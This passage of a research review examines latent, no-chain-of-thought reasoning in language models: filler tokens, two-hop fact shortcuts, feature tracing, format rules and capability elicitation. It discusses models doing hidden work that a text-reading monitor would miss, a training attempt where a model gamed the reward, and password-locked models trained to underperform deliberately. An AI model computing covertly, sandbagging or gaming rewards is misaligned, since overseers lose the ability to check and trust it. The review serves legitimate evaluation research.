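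So the filler computation looks like a single pass with more space, as expected from the limit on serial depth. The researchers say they compared the two methods visually on a single task, and they don't claim to have shown that the methods use different algorithms.

Changing a model's design can make filler work more like a chain of thought. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes how to add a state that an existing language model carries from each token to the next, so each filler token becomes another step in a sequence. After training with filler in place of part of the reasoning, the modified model scored 10 points higher with filler than without it. A model with the same training but no carried state scored lower with filler. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the modified model's gain.

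Training an ordinary transformer to use filler has mostly failed. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, and separately rewarded it for correct answers after filler. Its multiplication improved just as much without filler as with it. After the reward training, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with none. How the Claude models learned to use filler is unknown.

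### Does ordinary text serve as filler?

Someone who monitors a model by reading its text would worry most if the model could do unrelated work while writing ordinary sentences. A model can at least produce its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, it followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25.

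Filler can also help with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues instructed Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two 4-digit numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it. Filler did not reduce its accuracy on the other multiplications. Whether a product is odd depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so the check is easy. The model probably had trouble applying the rule while also preparing the answer.

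There is less evidence of such work in ordinary reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics problems, with rewards meant to teach it to work on the second problem while writing about the first. The model never learned to do this and found easier ways to earn the reward.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests more directly whether written reasoning serves only as filler. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question, then measured how probable the original answer remained. The answer became less probable on average in every model tested, which shows that the content of the text mattered. However, reasoning about another question may mislead a model as well as deprive it of useful steps, and the test can't rule out some hidden computation alongside the written steps. *Does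 Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit of a longer chain depends on what the extra tokens do rather than how many there are, although neither computation nor meaning alone fully explains its results.

### One model, several no-CoT scores

Without chain-of-thought, Opus 4.5 scores 46.8%, 58.7% or 59.8% on the same arithmetic problems, and DeepSeek V3 scores 31% or 61% on the equations, depending on the tokens between question and answer. A report that gives a single "no-CoT accuracy" without describing those tokens therefore omits something that can nearly double the result.

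Filler can also change which model scores higher. In the figures from Baherwani and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 is three points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic without filler and more than seven points behind with it. The ranking without filler matters to a company that will not use any, but each model's higher score is a better guide to its latent capability.

The cause of the gain doesn't matter much for a lower bound on latent capability, provided that the model wrote no reasoning. But a tester who tries 17 fillers and reports the best result is partly selecting for luck. Choosing the filler on one set of questions and measuring the score on another avoids this problem.

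The cause matters more when the tester wants to know how much a network computes in a given number of positions. If filler helps by shifting attention, as it seems to in Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the lower score understated what the network could do without extra room. If it helps by holding intermediate results, as in DeepSeek V3, the higher score measures a larger computation, and the model will reach that score only where its text includes similar room. An easy first check is to place the same filler before the question, which requires no access to the weights. If the gain remains, the filler can't be giving the model extra room to work on the question.

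## Does a correct immediate answer show reasoning?

A model that answers correctly without writing any reasoning may have used a shortcut. For example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question. The model is supposed to identify the performer as John Lennon, then identify Lennon's spouse as Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. But many texts mention the song and Ono together, so a model may get from the song to Ono without identifying Lennon.

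Some shortcuts use even less of the question. If it asks for a country, "the United States" is often a good guess, whoever the question is about. If it asks for the anthem of the country where the University of Washington is based, a model can guess the country from the university's name. To test whether models can link facts internally, researchers have tried to rule out these shortcuts by searching training text, inventing facts, and linking unrelated real facts.

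### Searching the training text

An easy check is to delete part of the question and see whether the model still gives the same answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) discarded questions that failed this check. For example, they would discard "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This catches many guesses, but it can miss a memorised answer that the model produces only when it gets the full question.

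In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) also looked for the source of such answers. Most developers don't release their training data, so the researchers searched six public training collections containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped a question if any document contained both its first entity and its answer, under any of their recorded names.

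They began with about 100,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and about 32,000 survived the filtering. Most had a year as the bridge entity, so the researchers kept only some of the year questions and ended with 7,232 questions. They also removed questions if another language model could guess the country from a name. Natalie Portman is one of their suitable examples, because nothing in her name suggests she was born in Israel.

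The score covers only questions for which the model can supply each of the two facts separately. It excludes correct answers that the model also gave without details of the first entity, and replies in which the model named the bridge entity before the answer.

| Bridge entity | Questions | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | The anthem of the country where a university is based | 82.6% | 84.5% |
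| Year | 6,975 | The Nobel laureate in literature in the year of a person's birth | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The other 91 questions link facts through a city or a university, and are too few for reliable percentages. The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions link facts through a year. The same models would have looked very good at linking facts on a test with mostly country questions. GPT-4o got 92.8% right overall when it could write out its reasoning.

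Shortcuts greatly affect such scores. The researchers built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but without the safeguards, and models scored about three times as high on it. They also found that in Compositional Celebrities, an earlier two-hop test, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection for 85% of the questions.

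Scores on country questions stayed high under a stricter check. Yang and colleagues used Google Search to remove every question whose first entity and answer appeared together on any indexed page. Scores fell by only about 3% of their previous value, although just five of the 41 models had 30 or more usable questions left. They speculate that models may learn to link facts about countries because training text combines such facts more often than it combines facts about years.

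The evidence is firmer for OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published its training text in the order they used it. The researchers found 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts, but the first entity and the answer never appeared together in a training sequence. OLMo answered 13 of them correctly at at least one of 557 saved stages of training. That is a lenient standard, but in 12 of the 13 cases the correct answers began only after the model had learned both facts.

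### Inventing the facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) used invented facts, which no model could have learned beforehand. They made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

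The researchers divided the triplets into two groups. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. These examples gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every item in 30 wordings and trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

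All four models recalled the individual facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write "Hay" first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other answers.

One possible cause is where the network stores each fact. Results move only upward through the layers, so a single pass can link two facts only if it can retrieve the first in a lower layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone would leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones. Accuracy stayed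 at chance, as it did when they trained the network to represent the spouse in its activations partway through the question.

Their explanation is that the network learns to use "Hay" in two different ways. It learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but to start from Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The activations that suit one use may not suit the other. A model that writes "Hay" avoids this problem because it then reads the word as an ordinary input token.

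The models did better in other conditions. Llama answered some two-hop questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when the prompt listed both facts among those for ten other triplets. The shared-document result is ambiguous. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document makes Russ a direct clue to Showing, which is the kind of shortcut Yang and colleagues tried to remove. When facts about ten other couples separated the two facts in the document, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still gave the correct city more probability than a random one.

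The most convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked about real properties of her favourite language, such as its creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and immediately gave the correct answer to about 20% of the two-hop questions. Llama didn't know about a third of the real facts, so its success rate on the questions it could have answered was higher than 20%.

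No training document could have linked Nadia Virtanen to Scala's creator. In another of the sets, the model could have guessed her country of birth, Finland, from her surname, which is common there. But a surname is no clue to a favourite programming language, so it is hard to explain the whole result without two internal steps.

Balesni and colleagues warn that a tester who uses only real facts may mistake memorised associations for reasoning, which they call a spurious success. They also warn that testing only invented facts may lead to the conclusion that models can't link facts at all, when the failure comes from the artificial way the models learned them. They couldn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. Pretraining may have taught the network to use Scala to recall other facts, but the network had no such preparation for Hay.

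### Linking unrelated facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt used questions that combine real facts in ways ordinary text almost never does. One three-hop question was to give the birth year of the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for a film released in the year 1900 plus Michael Faraday's age at death. Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a film released in 1975, and Nicholson was born in 1937. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing any steps.

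The dataset has several guards against guessing and recall:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The same applies to the intermediate values.
- The facts in a question are unrelated, which makes it unlikely that a document links the first to the last.
- Every step requires some recall. Greenblatt avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him.
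- No question uses the same kind of step twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

He also checked that the questions were answerable. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recalled 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The table shows results for immediate answers, with and without the numbers 1 to 300 as filler.

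| Model | Two hops, without and with filler | Three hops, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

Older models did much worse. GPT-4's best results were 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 34% with filler and 18% without are both far above what guessing could produce. Opus 4's three-hop results are close enough to the guessing rate that guessing might explain them. Greenblatt didn't search training text as Yang and colleagues did, so Gemini may have memorised a few of the answers, but memorisation is unlikely to account for a third of them. If Gemini answered without writing out any reasoning, which Greenblatt thinks likely but could not fully confirm, it linked three facts internally on many of these questions.

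The results also depend on which facts the questions use. When two-hop questions used more prominent facts, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suspects that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this easier set left out. A difference between two models' scores may therefore reflect which facts they know as much as how well they can combine them.

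He separated recalling facts from linking them by giving Opus 4.5 the facts. The prompt contained a table for each step, such as a list of years and Nobel laureates, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model could evidently follow four links, but recalling each fact from its weights along the way was much harder.

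A single striking question is weak evidence either way. The question about Euler's age at death and the faces of a cube comes from Leo Gao, who predicted in 2023 that models would continue to struggle with such questions. Gemini 3 Pro now gets it right about 80% of the time with filler, but it scored 36% on a set of similar questions.

### Old competition problems

Recall can distort mathematics tests in the same way. A model may have memorised the answers if its training data contained the test problems and their solutions, which is called contamination. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt describes trying well-known problems from the MATH benchmark and from past papers of two student competitions, the AIME and its qualifier, the AMC. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on them without a chain of thought, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems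 were.

If a model has to work out each answer, it should fail more often on harder problems, because they need more steps or steps that are harder to find. This effect should be stronger when the model can't write anything down, because it has a limited number of layers in which to compute the answer. Recalling an answer takes no more steps for a hard problem than for an easy one, so memorisation would produce a success rate that stays level as difficulty increases.

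The high AIME score is also suspicious because the same model scored only 45% to 51% on the 907 mostly easier and less familiar problems that Greenblatt collected instead. A model that could work out AIME answers in its activations would be unlikely to fail half of a set made up mainly of middle-school competition problems.

Opus 4.5 had rated the difficulty of the problems, so poor ratings could have hidden a real relationship. But its ratings worked well on the new set, where its success fell smoothly as the rated difficulty rose. About 600 problems in that set came from MATHCOUNTS, a competition for middle-school students, about 250 from Hungarian school competitions, and about 40 from a university-run contest held after the model's training data ended. The model did about equally well on problems of similar difficulty from each source, which would be surprising if it had memorised many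 answers from the older contests.

A falling success rate doesn't rule out memorised answers. The model may have memorised only some of them, and websites may copy easy problems most often. Greenblatt thinks most of his problems were probably in the training data, though usually without the answer beside them. A tester who needs more certainty can change the numbers in each problem or generate new problems, as he did for his arithmetic test.

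### Finding the bridge entity

All of this evidence comes from answers. With access to the activations, researchers can look for the intermediate step itself.

Biran and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the activation at the word "Imagine" in the question and inserted it into a different prompt that gets the model to describe whatever is in that position. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the activation must have contained information that identified him. When the models had answered the two-hop question correctly, this worked in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

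The two steps also happened in the right order. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the last word of the song's title. The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the question. In most cases, the researchers also detected information passing between these two positions, mainly in the middle layers.

But the bridge entity appeared almost as often when the models got the question wrong, in 41% to 78% of cases. Finding Lennon in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model used that information. Biran and colleagues suspected that in many failures the network identified him too late, after the layers that could retrieve his wife's name. To test this, they copied an activation from a higher layer back into a lower one and let the network continue from there, so that it could use those layers after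 identifying Lennon.

Some choice of layers corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. This count is generous because a network with 32 layers has 496 such choices, and only one had to succeed. The result still fits the idea that the network sometimes has both facts but can't use them in the right order.

Changing the intermediate step, as in the filler experiments, is a stronger test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network from features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital"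 to produce "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still named Dallas, a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer.

The same tracing also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route. Recall and reasoning can thus both contribute to an answer, and it may not be possible to credit just one of them. Filtering by training text, as Yang and colleagues do, makes successes more trustworthy as evidence of reasoning, but it also discards some questions that models answer by reasoning. It would remove this question because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, even though the tracing shows that the model takes the intermediate step.

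Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The Dallas case shows that two-step recall happens in a production model, but it doesn't show how often.

Even a model designed to reason in its activations may rely on shortcuts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with COCONUT, which feeds activations back into the model in place of written steps. They swapped these hidden steps between questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test before the swap and 61.0% after. When they swapped written chains of thought instead, its score fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. The hidden steps evidently contributed very little on this test, though many knowledge questions need few intermediate steps.

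### Mental arithmetic

A model can't have memorised the answer to every possible addition, so it must compute some of the sums it gets right, but it may use a method the tester didn't have in mind.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had worked that way, so a tester can't rely on a model's own account of an immediate answer.

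The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example when the model predicts the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had therefore learned a general step that it could apply in unfamiliar contexts.

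*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines individual neurons in four open-weight models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using problems such as 226 − 68 that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more probable as the answer.

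No single neuron of this kind determines the answer, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose we add two invented neurons to the first. One favours numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. The other favours numbers that are two more than a multiple of three, which leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like these. They call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise individual sums.

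*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a more orderly mechanism in the same kind of network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating around it, much as someone adds hours by moving the hand of a clock. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a representation that repeats every ten numbers would also produce a neuron that responds to every number ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings about such repeating patterns as one part of a more complex mechanism.

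### Do heuristics count?

Whether a bundle of heuristics counts as the computation being tested depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the score.

A correct immediate answer should count towards a lower bound on what a model can do internally if it comes from rules that also work on new problems. There are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, but Nikankin and colleagues attribute most of Llama's performance on addition to about 3,200 neurons. If a model's rules give the right answer for sums that weren't in its training data, the model can add, at least within that range. People also add by combining memorised sums of single digits, and we still say they can add. A memorised answer to an old AIME problem is different, because it doesn't help the model solve a new one.

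The addition method taught in school works for numbers of any length, but a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help to add two seven-digit numbers. A model that can add three-digit numbers internally may therefore fail on longer ones, so a tester has to check those separately.

Heuristics are weaker evidence of long internal chains of reasoning, which matter most to supervisors who read a model's text. The rules for 36 + 59 run largely in parallel, so a correct answer requires few sequential steps. A problem in which one step uses the result of another is a better test. Lindsey and colleagues traced a small example, (4 + 5) × 3, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9" but, because the expression continued, also fed the 9 into the multiplication. The individual steps may be simple lookups, but the model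 used the result of one as the input to another without writing it down.

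## Does a wrong immediate answer show a missing ability?

A model can give wrong immediate answers on a task it has the ability to do. Qwen3.5-397B's score on 4-digit multiplication rose from 0% to 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues added ten worked examples to the prompt. There are 81 million ordered pairs of 4-digit numbers, so ten solved problems can't teach a network to multiply the rest. The model must already have been able to do most of these multiplications when it scored 0%. Baherwani and colleagues remark that filler doesn't help when the model "cannot solve the task" without it, but the model failed here because of the prompt, not because it lacked the ability.

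### What examples and repeats change

The examples probably helped by showing the model what a reply should look like. Filler could undo this benefit even with ten examples. The table shows how adding about 100 filler tokens of various kinds affected the 90.6%.

| Filler | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
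| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| US states | −89.7 |
| Animals | −90.6 |

The model got the lowest scores in the table because it abandoned the short answer format. This may also explain some of the drops in the middle of the table, which are more likely to mislead because a tester who sees 0% will look for a fault in the test, but would probably report the 74% scored with the alphabet as filler.

Other models depend less on examples. Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% on multiplication with none and 70.3% with ten.

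Other changes besides showing the format can also raise a low score. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt also asked for sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). These are easier than the study's two-hop questions because the model can look up both facts in parallel.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.5, correct sums |
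|---|---|
| No examples, question asked once | 64.7% |
| No examples, question repeated five times | 84.7% |
| Ten examples, question repeated five times | 85.7% |

Repeating the question removed more than half of the wrong answers, even though the prompt contained no examples of correct replies. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats can replace examples here. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with repeats alone than with repeats and examples together, so a tester can't assume that the longest prompt will give the best results.

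### Rules about the form of the reply

A no-CoT test nearly always includes a rule about the reply, such as "just the number". Following a rule can make a model less accurate even when the rule has nothing to do with the question. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that asking models to avoid certain words or tokens made their responses 14% to 48% worse.

Most research here concerns structured formats such as JSON, which divides a reply into labelled fields that a program can read. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that strict formats lowered then-current models' scores on reasoning tasks, though not always on classification. The formats had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field first in every reply. Its reasoning came too late to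 help, so the task was effectively a no-CoT test.

The largest drop in the study shows how hard such results are to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. The second figure varied widely with the wording of the prompt. About 60% of the model's JSON replies on these problems contained formatting errors that stopped a program from reading them, so a large part of the drop may be unrelated to mathematics. But formatting errors can't explain every case. Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letter task even though a program could read nearly all of its replies.

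The company .txt, which sells software for structured output, replied to the study. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison with free text was unfair. Later work has largely supported this objection with respect to the software, but has not supported the conclusion that formats are harmless.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it during decoding, which earlier studies had mixed. To enforce a format, the decoding software blocks every token that would break it. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered them by a further 1.6. For three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the request did not lower scores on average.

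Enforcement still caused one large drop in accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems in free text but only 29.5% when the software enforced XML, another structured format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with XML enforced. Anyone who saw only the two XML scores would conclude that the newer model had lost most of its mathematical ability.

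The average losses don't apply directly to no-CoT tests. In these experiments the models could write out their reasoning inside the format, and their losses were largest where the format made their replies much shorter or much longer. Part of the loss therefore probably came from dropping written steps, which a no-CoT test removes anyway.

### Can a tester enforce a format safely?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Suppose the software allows only some tokens at each step, for example digits. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step $t$, after the earlier tokens of the correct answer $Y^*$. Then

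$$P_{\text{enforced}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.3, other numbers 0.2 and words 0.5, then $Z_1$ is 0.5 and enforcement raises the correct answer to 0.6.

The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the format allows the correct answer. The losses that Lee and colleagues measured don't contradict it, because their software also restricted the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that this can help or hurt. A no-CoT test has no written reasoning to disturb, so a tester who controls the decoding can allow only digits, which also rules out most leakage. Doing this on Qwen3.5-397B would be an easy way to find out whether the 0% was purely due to format, although the proof guarantees only that the score won't fall.

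Enforcing a format also makes the errors it causes harder to recognize. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, keeping to a format can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity. The concern is that the model then gives a wrong answer in a valid format, which a scoring program will count as an ordinary mistake.

### Demands that weigh more on small models

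Psychologists who study children call such obstacles task demands, meaning challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Presenting sums as stories about apples adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. In one trick question, a coat and a chair cost $13 in total, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. The more demanding version required the model to write the answer, while in the less demanding version the researchers compared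 the probabilities it gave to $1.50 and $3.

The researchers ran similar comparisons on number patterns, word prediction and grammar. Models generally scored higher on the less demanding version, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant in every area except trick questions like the one about the coat. The researchers also tested a single model, OLMo 7B, on number patterns and word prediction at different points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding versions.

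These models are old, and the size of the gaps probably doesn't apply to current ones, but the pattern matters for comparisons. When a small and a large model, or models from successive generations, are given the same no-CoT test, some of the difference in their scores may come from how well they handle the test's rules.

Comparing probabilities is a useful check on a failed immediate answer, but it can make the question too easy. A model might give 18902532 a higher probability than 18902537 as the product of 4827 and 3916 only because 7 × 6 ends in 2. The comparison should therefore use wrong answers that a simple rule can't exclude.

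### Models trained to reason at length

A reasoning model may also do badly because the test interrupts the way it normally works. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, studied R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model that normally writes a long chain of thought before its solution. They filled its thinking block in advance with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and let it continue.

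With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on problems from the 2023 AMC when it skipped the thinking block and 28.9% when it began thinking as usual. In the second condition, the software ended the thinking at the limit and forced a final answer. The weights and the token limit were the same, so the lower score mainly reflects the effect of cutting off a long chain of thought. With about 3,500 tokens, the model's single-attempt score was higher with thinking.

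*AdaptThink* (2025) reports a similar result with an empty thinking block. Skipping the thinking worked as well or better on simple problems, and thinking helped notably only on hard ones.

Neither study tests internal computation, because the models still wrote step-by-step solutions after skipping the thinking block. The studies also don't show whether training a model to reason at length makes it worse at answering immediately. One way to find out would be to give the same no-CoT test to a reasoning model and an ordinary model built from the same base. Ma and colleagues compared such models on written solutions, and the reasoning model did much better on AIME and programming problems even without its thinking block.

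### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

If many prompts fail, a tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on examples of the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how well fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompts don't reveal.

They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For instance, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, a prompt with ten solved multiplications is reasonable, so Qwen3.5-397B possessed an ability that it didn't exhibit.

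Natural examples of hidden abilities are rare, so the researchers made some. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these locked models without the password.

On programming and mathematics problems with written solutions, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the models answered without a chain of thought, recovery took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest this is because a written solution is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter, which carries at most two bits when there are four options. Testers who fine-tune a model to answer immediately will therefore probably need more examples, even if the model already has the ability.

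Fine-tuning on one group of school subjects also restored much of the performance on others, even when each group required a different password.

Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. They also tried rewarding correct answers instead of giving examples, but this worked only when the locked model already found good answers often enough. It worked badly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever succeeded. If a model scores 0% in a no-CoT test, there are no correct answers for this method to reward.

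These results may make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. The researchers had trained the models on the same tasks before hiding the abilities, which probably made those abilities easier to recover. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later.

### Training away the written steps

Much longer training can produce immediate answers that no prompt would have drawn from the original model. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few tokens at a time, training it further after each removal. For 12 × 34, the model begins by writing the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then remove the first digit of this working, then the next, until the model goes straight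 from the question to the answer. Every number is written with its digits reversed, so the model produces the last digit of the product first and can handle the carries in order.

They trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 problems of each size. The table compares three ways of training it.

| Training | 4-digit | 5-digit | 7-digit | 9-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
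| With written steps, which it also writes in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On immediate answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| With steps that gradually disappear | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method that had more limited success. It trains a network to reproduce the activations of another network that writes out its steps. This raised the accuracy of the larger GPT-2 Medium on 5-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%.

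Failure after fine-tuning may reflect the training method as much as the limits of the network. The bottom row shows that a network this small can multiply 9-digit numbers internally, given different training. A tester who saw only the middle row, with its score of 0% after 808,000 examples, might well decide that the network was too small for the task.

The gains were smaller on school math word problems. Mistral 7B solved 38% after ordinary training on immediate answers, 51% after training that gradually removed the steps, and 68% when it could write the steps. Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without writing some of the steps.

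But fine-tuning changes the model itself, not just the conditions under which it is tested, so the 99% doesn't measure GPT-2's latent ability before the training. A score after fine-tuning is evidence about the original model only if the training revealed an ability that was already there.

Training seems to have built the ability to multiply without writing out the steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examines a model that learned from written steps and now answers without them. Its attention heads store the products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieve them to compute later digits of the answer. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task lacked these representations. Adding a training target that made the network track the running sum was also enough for it to learn to multiply.

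### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one, and points out that both can start from the same score. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it may each score 0% before training and 90% afterwards, so telling them apart requires some other measurement.

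The number of training examples is the most obvious clue to whether training taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, but 808,000 multiplications could plausibly teach a network to multiply. Between these extremes, the count is hard to interpret because a one-letter example provides far less information than a page of code. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* therefore proposes measuring, in bits, how much information about the task the training stores in the model's weights. Training should store few bits if it reveals an existing ability and many if it teaches a new one.

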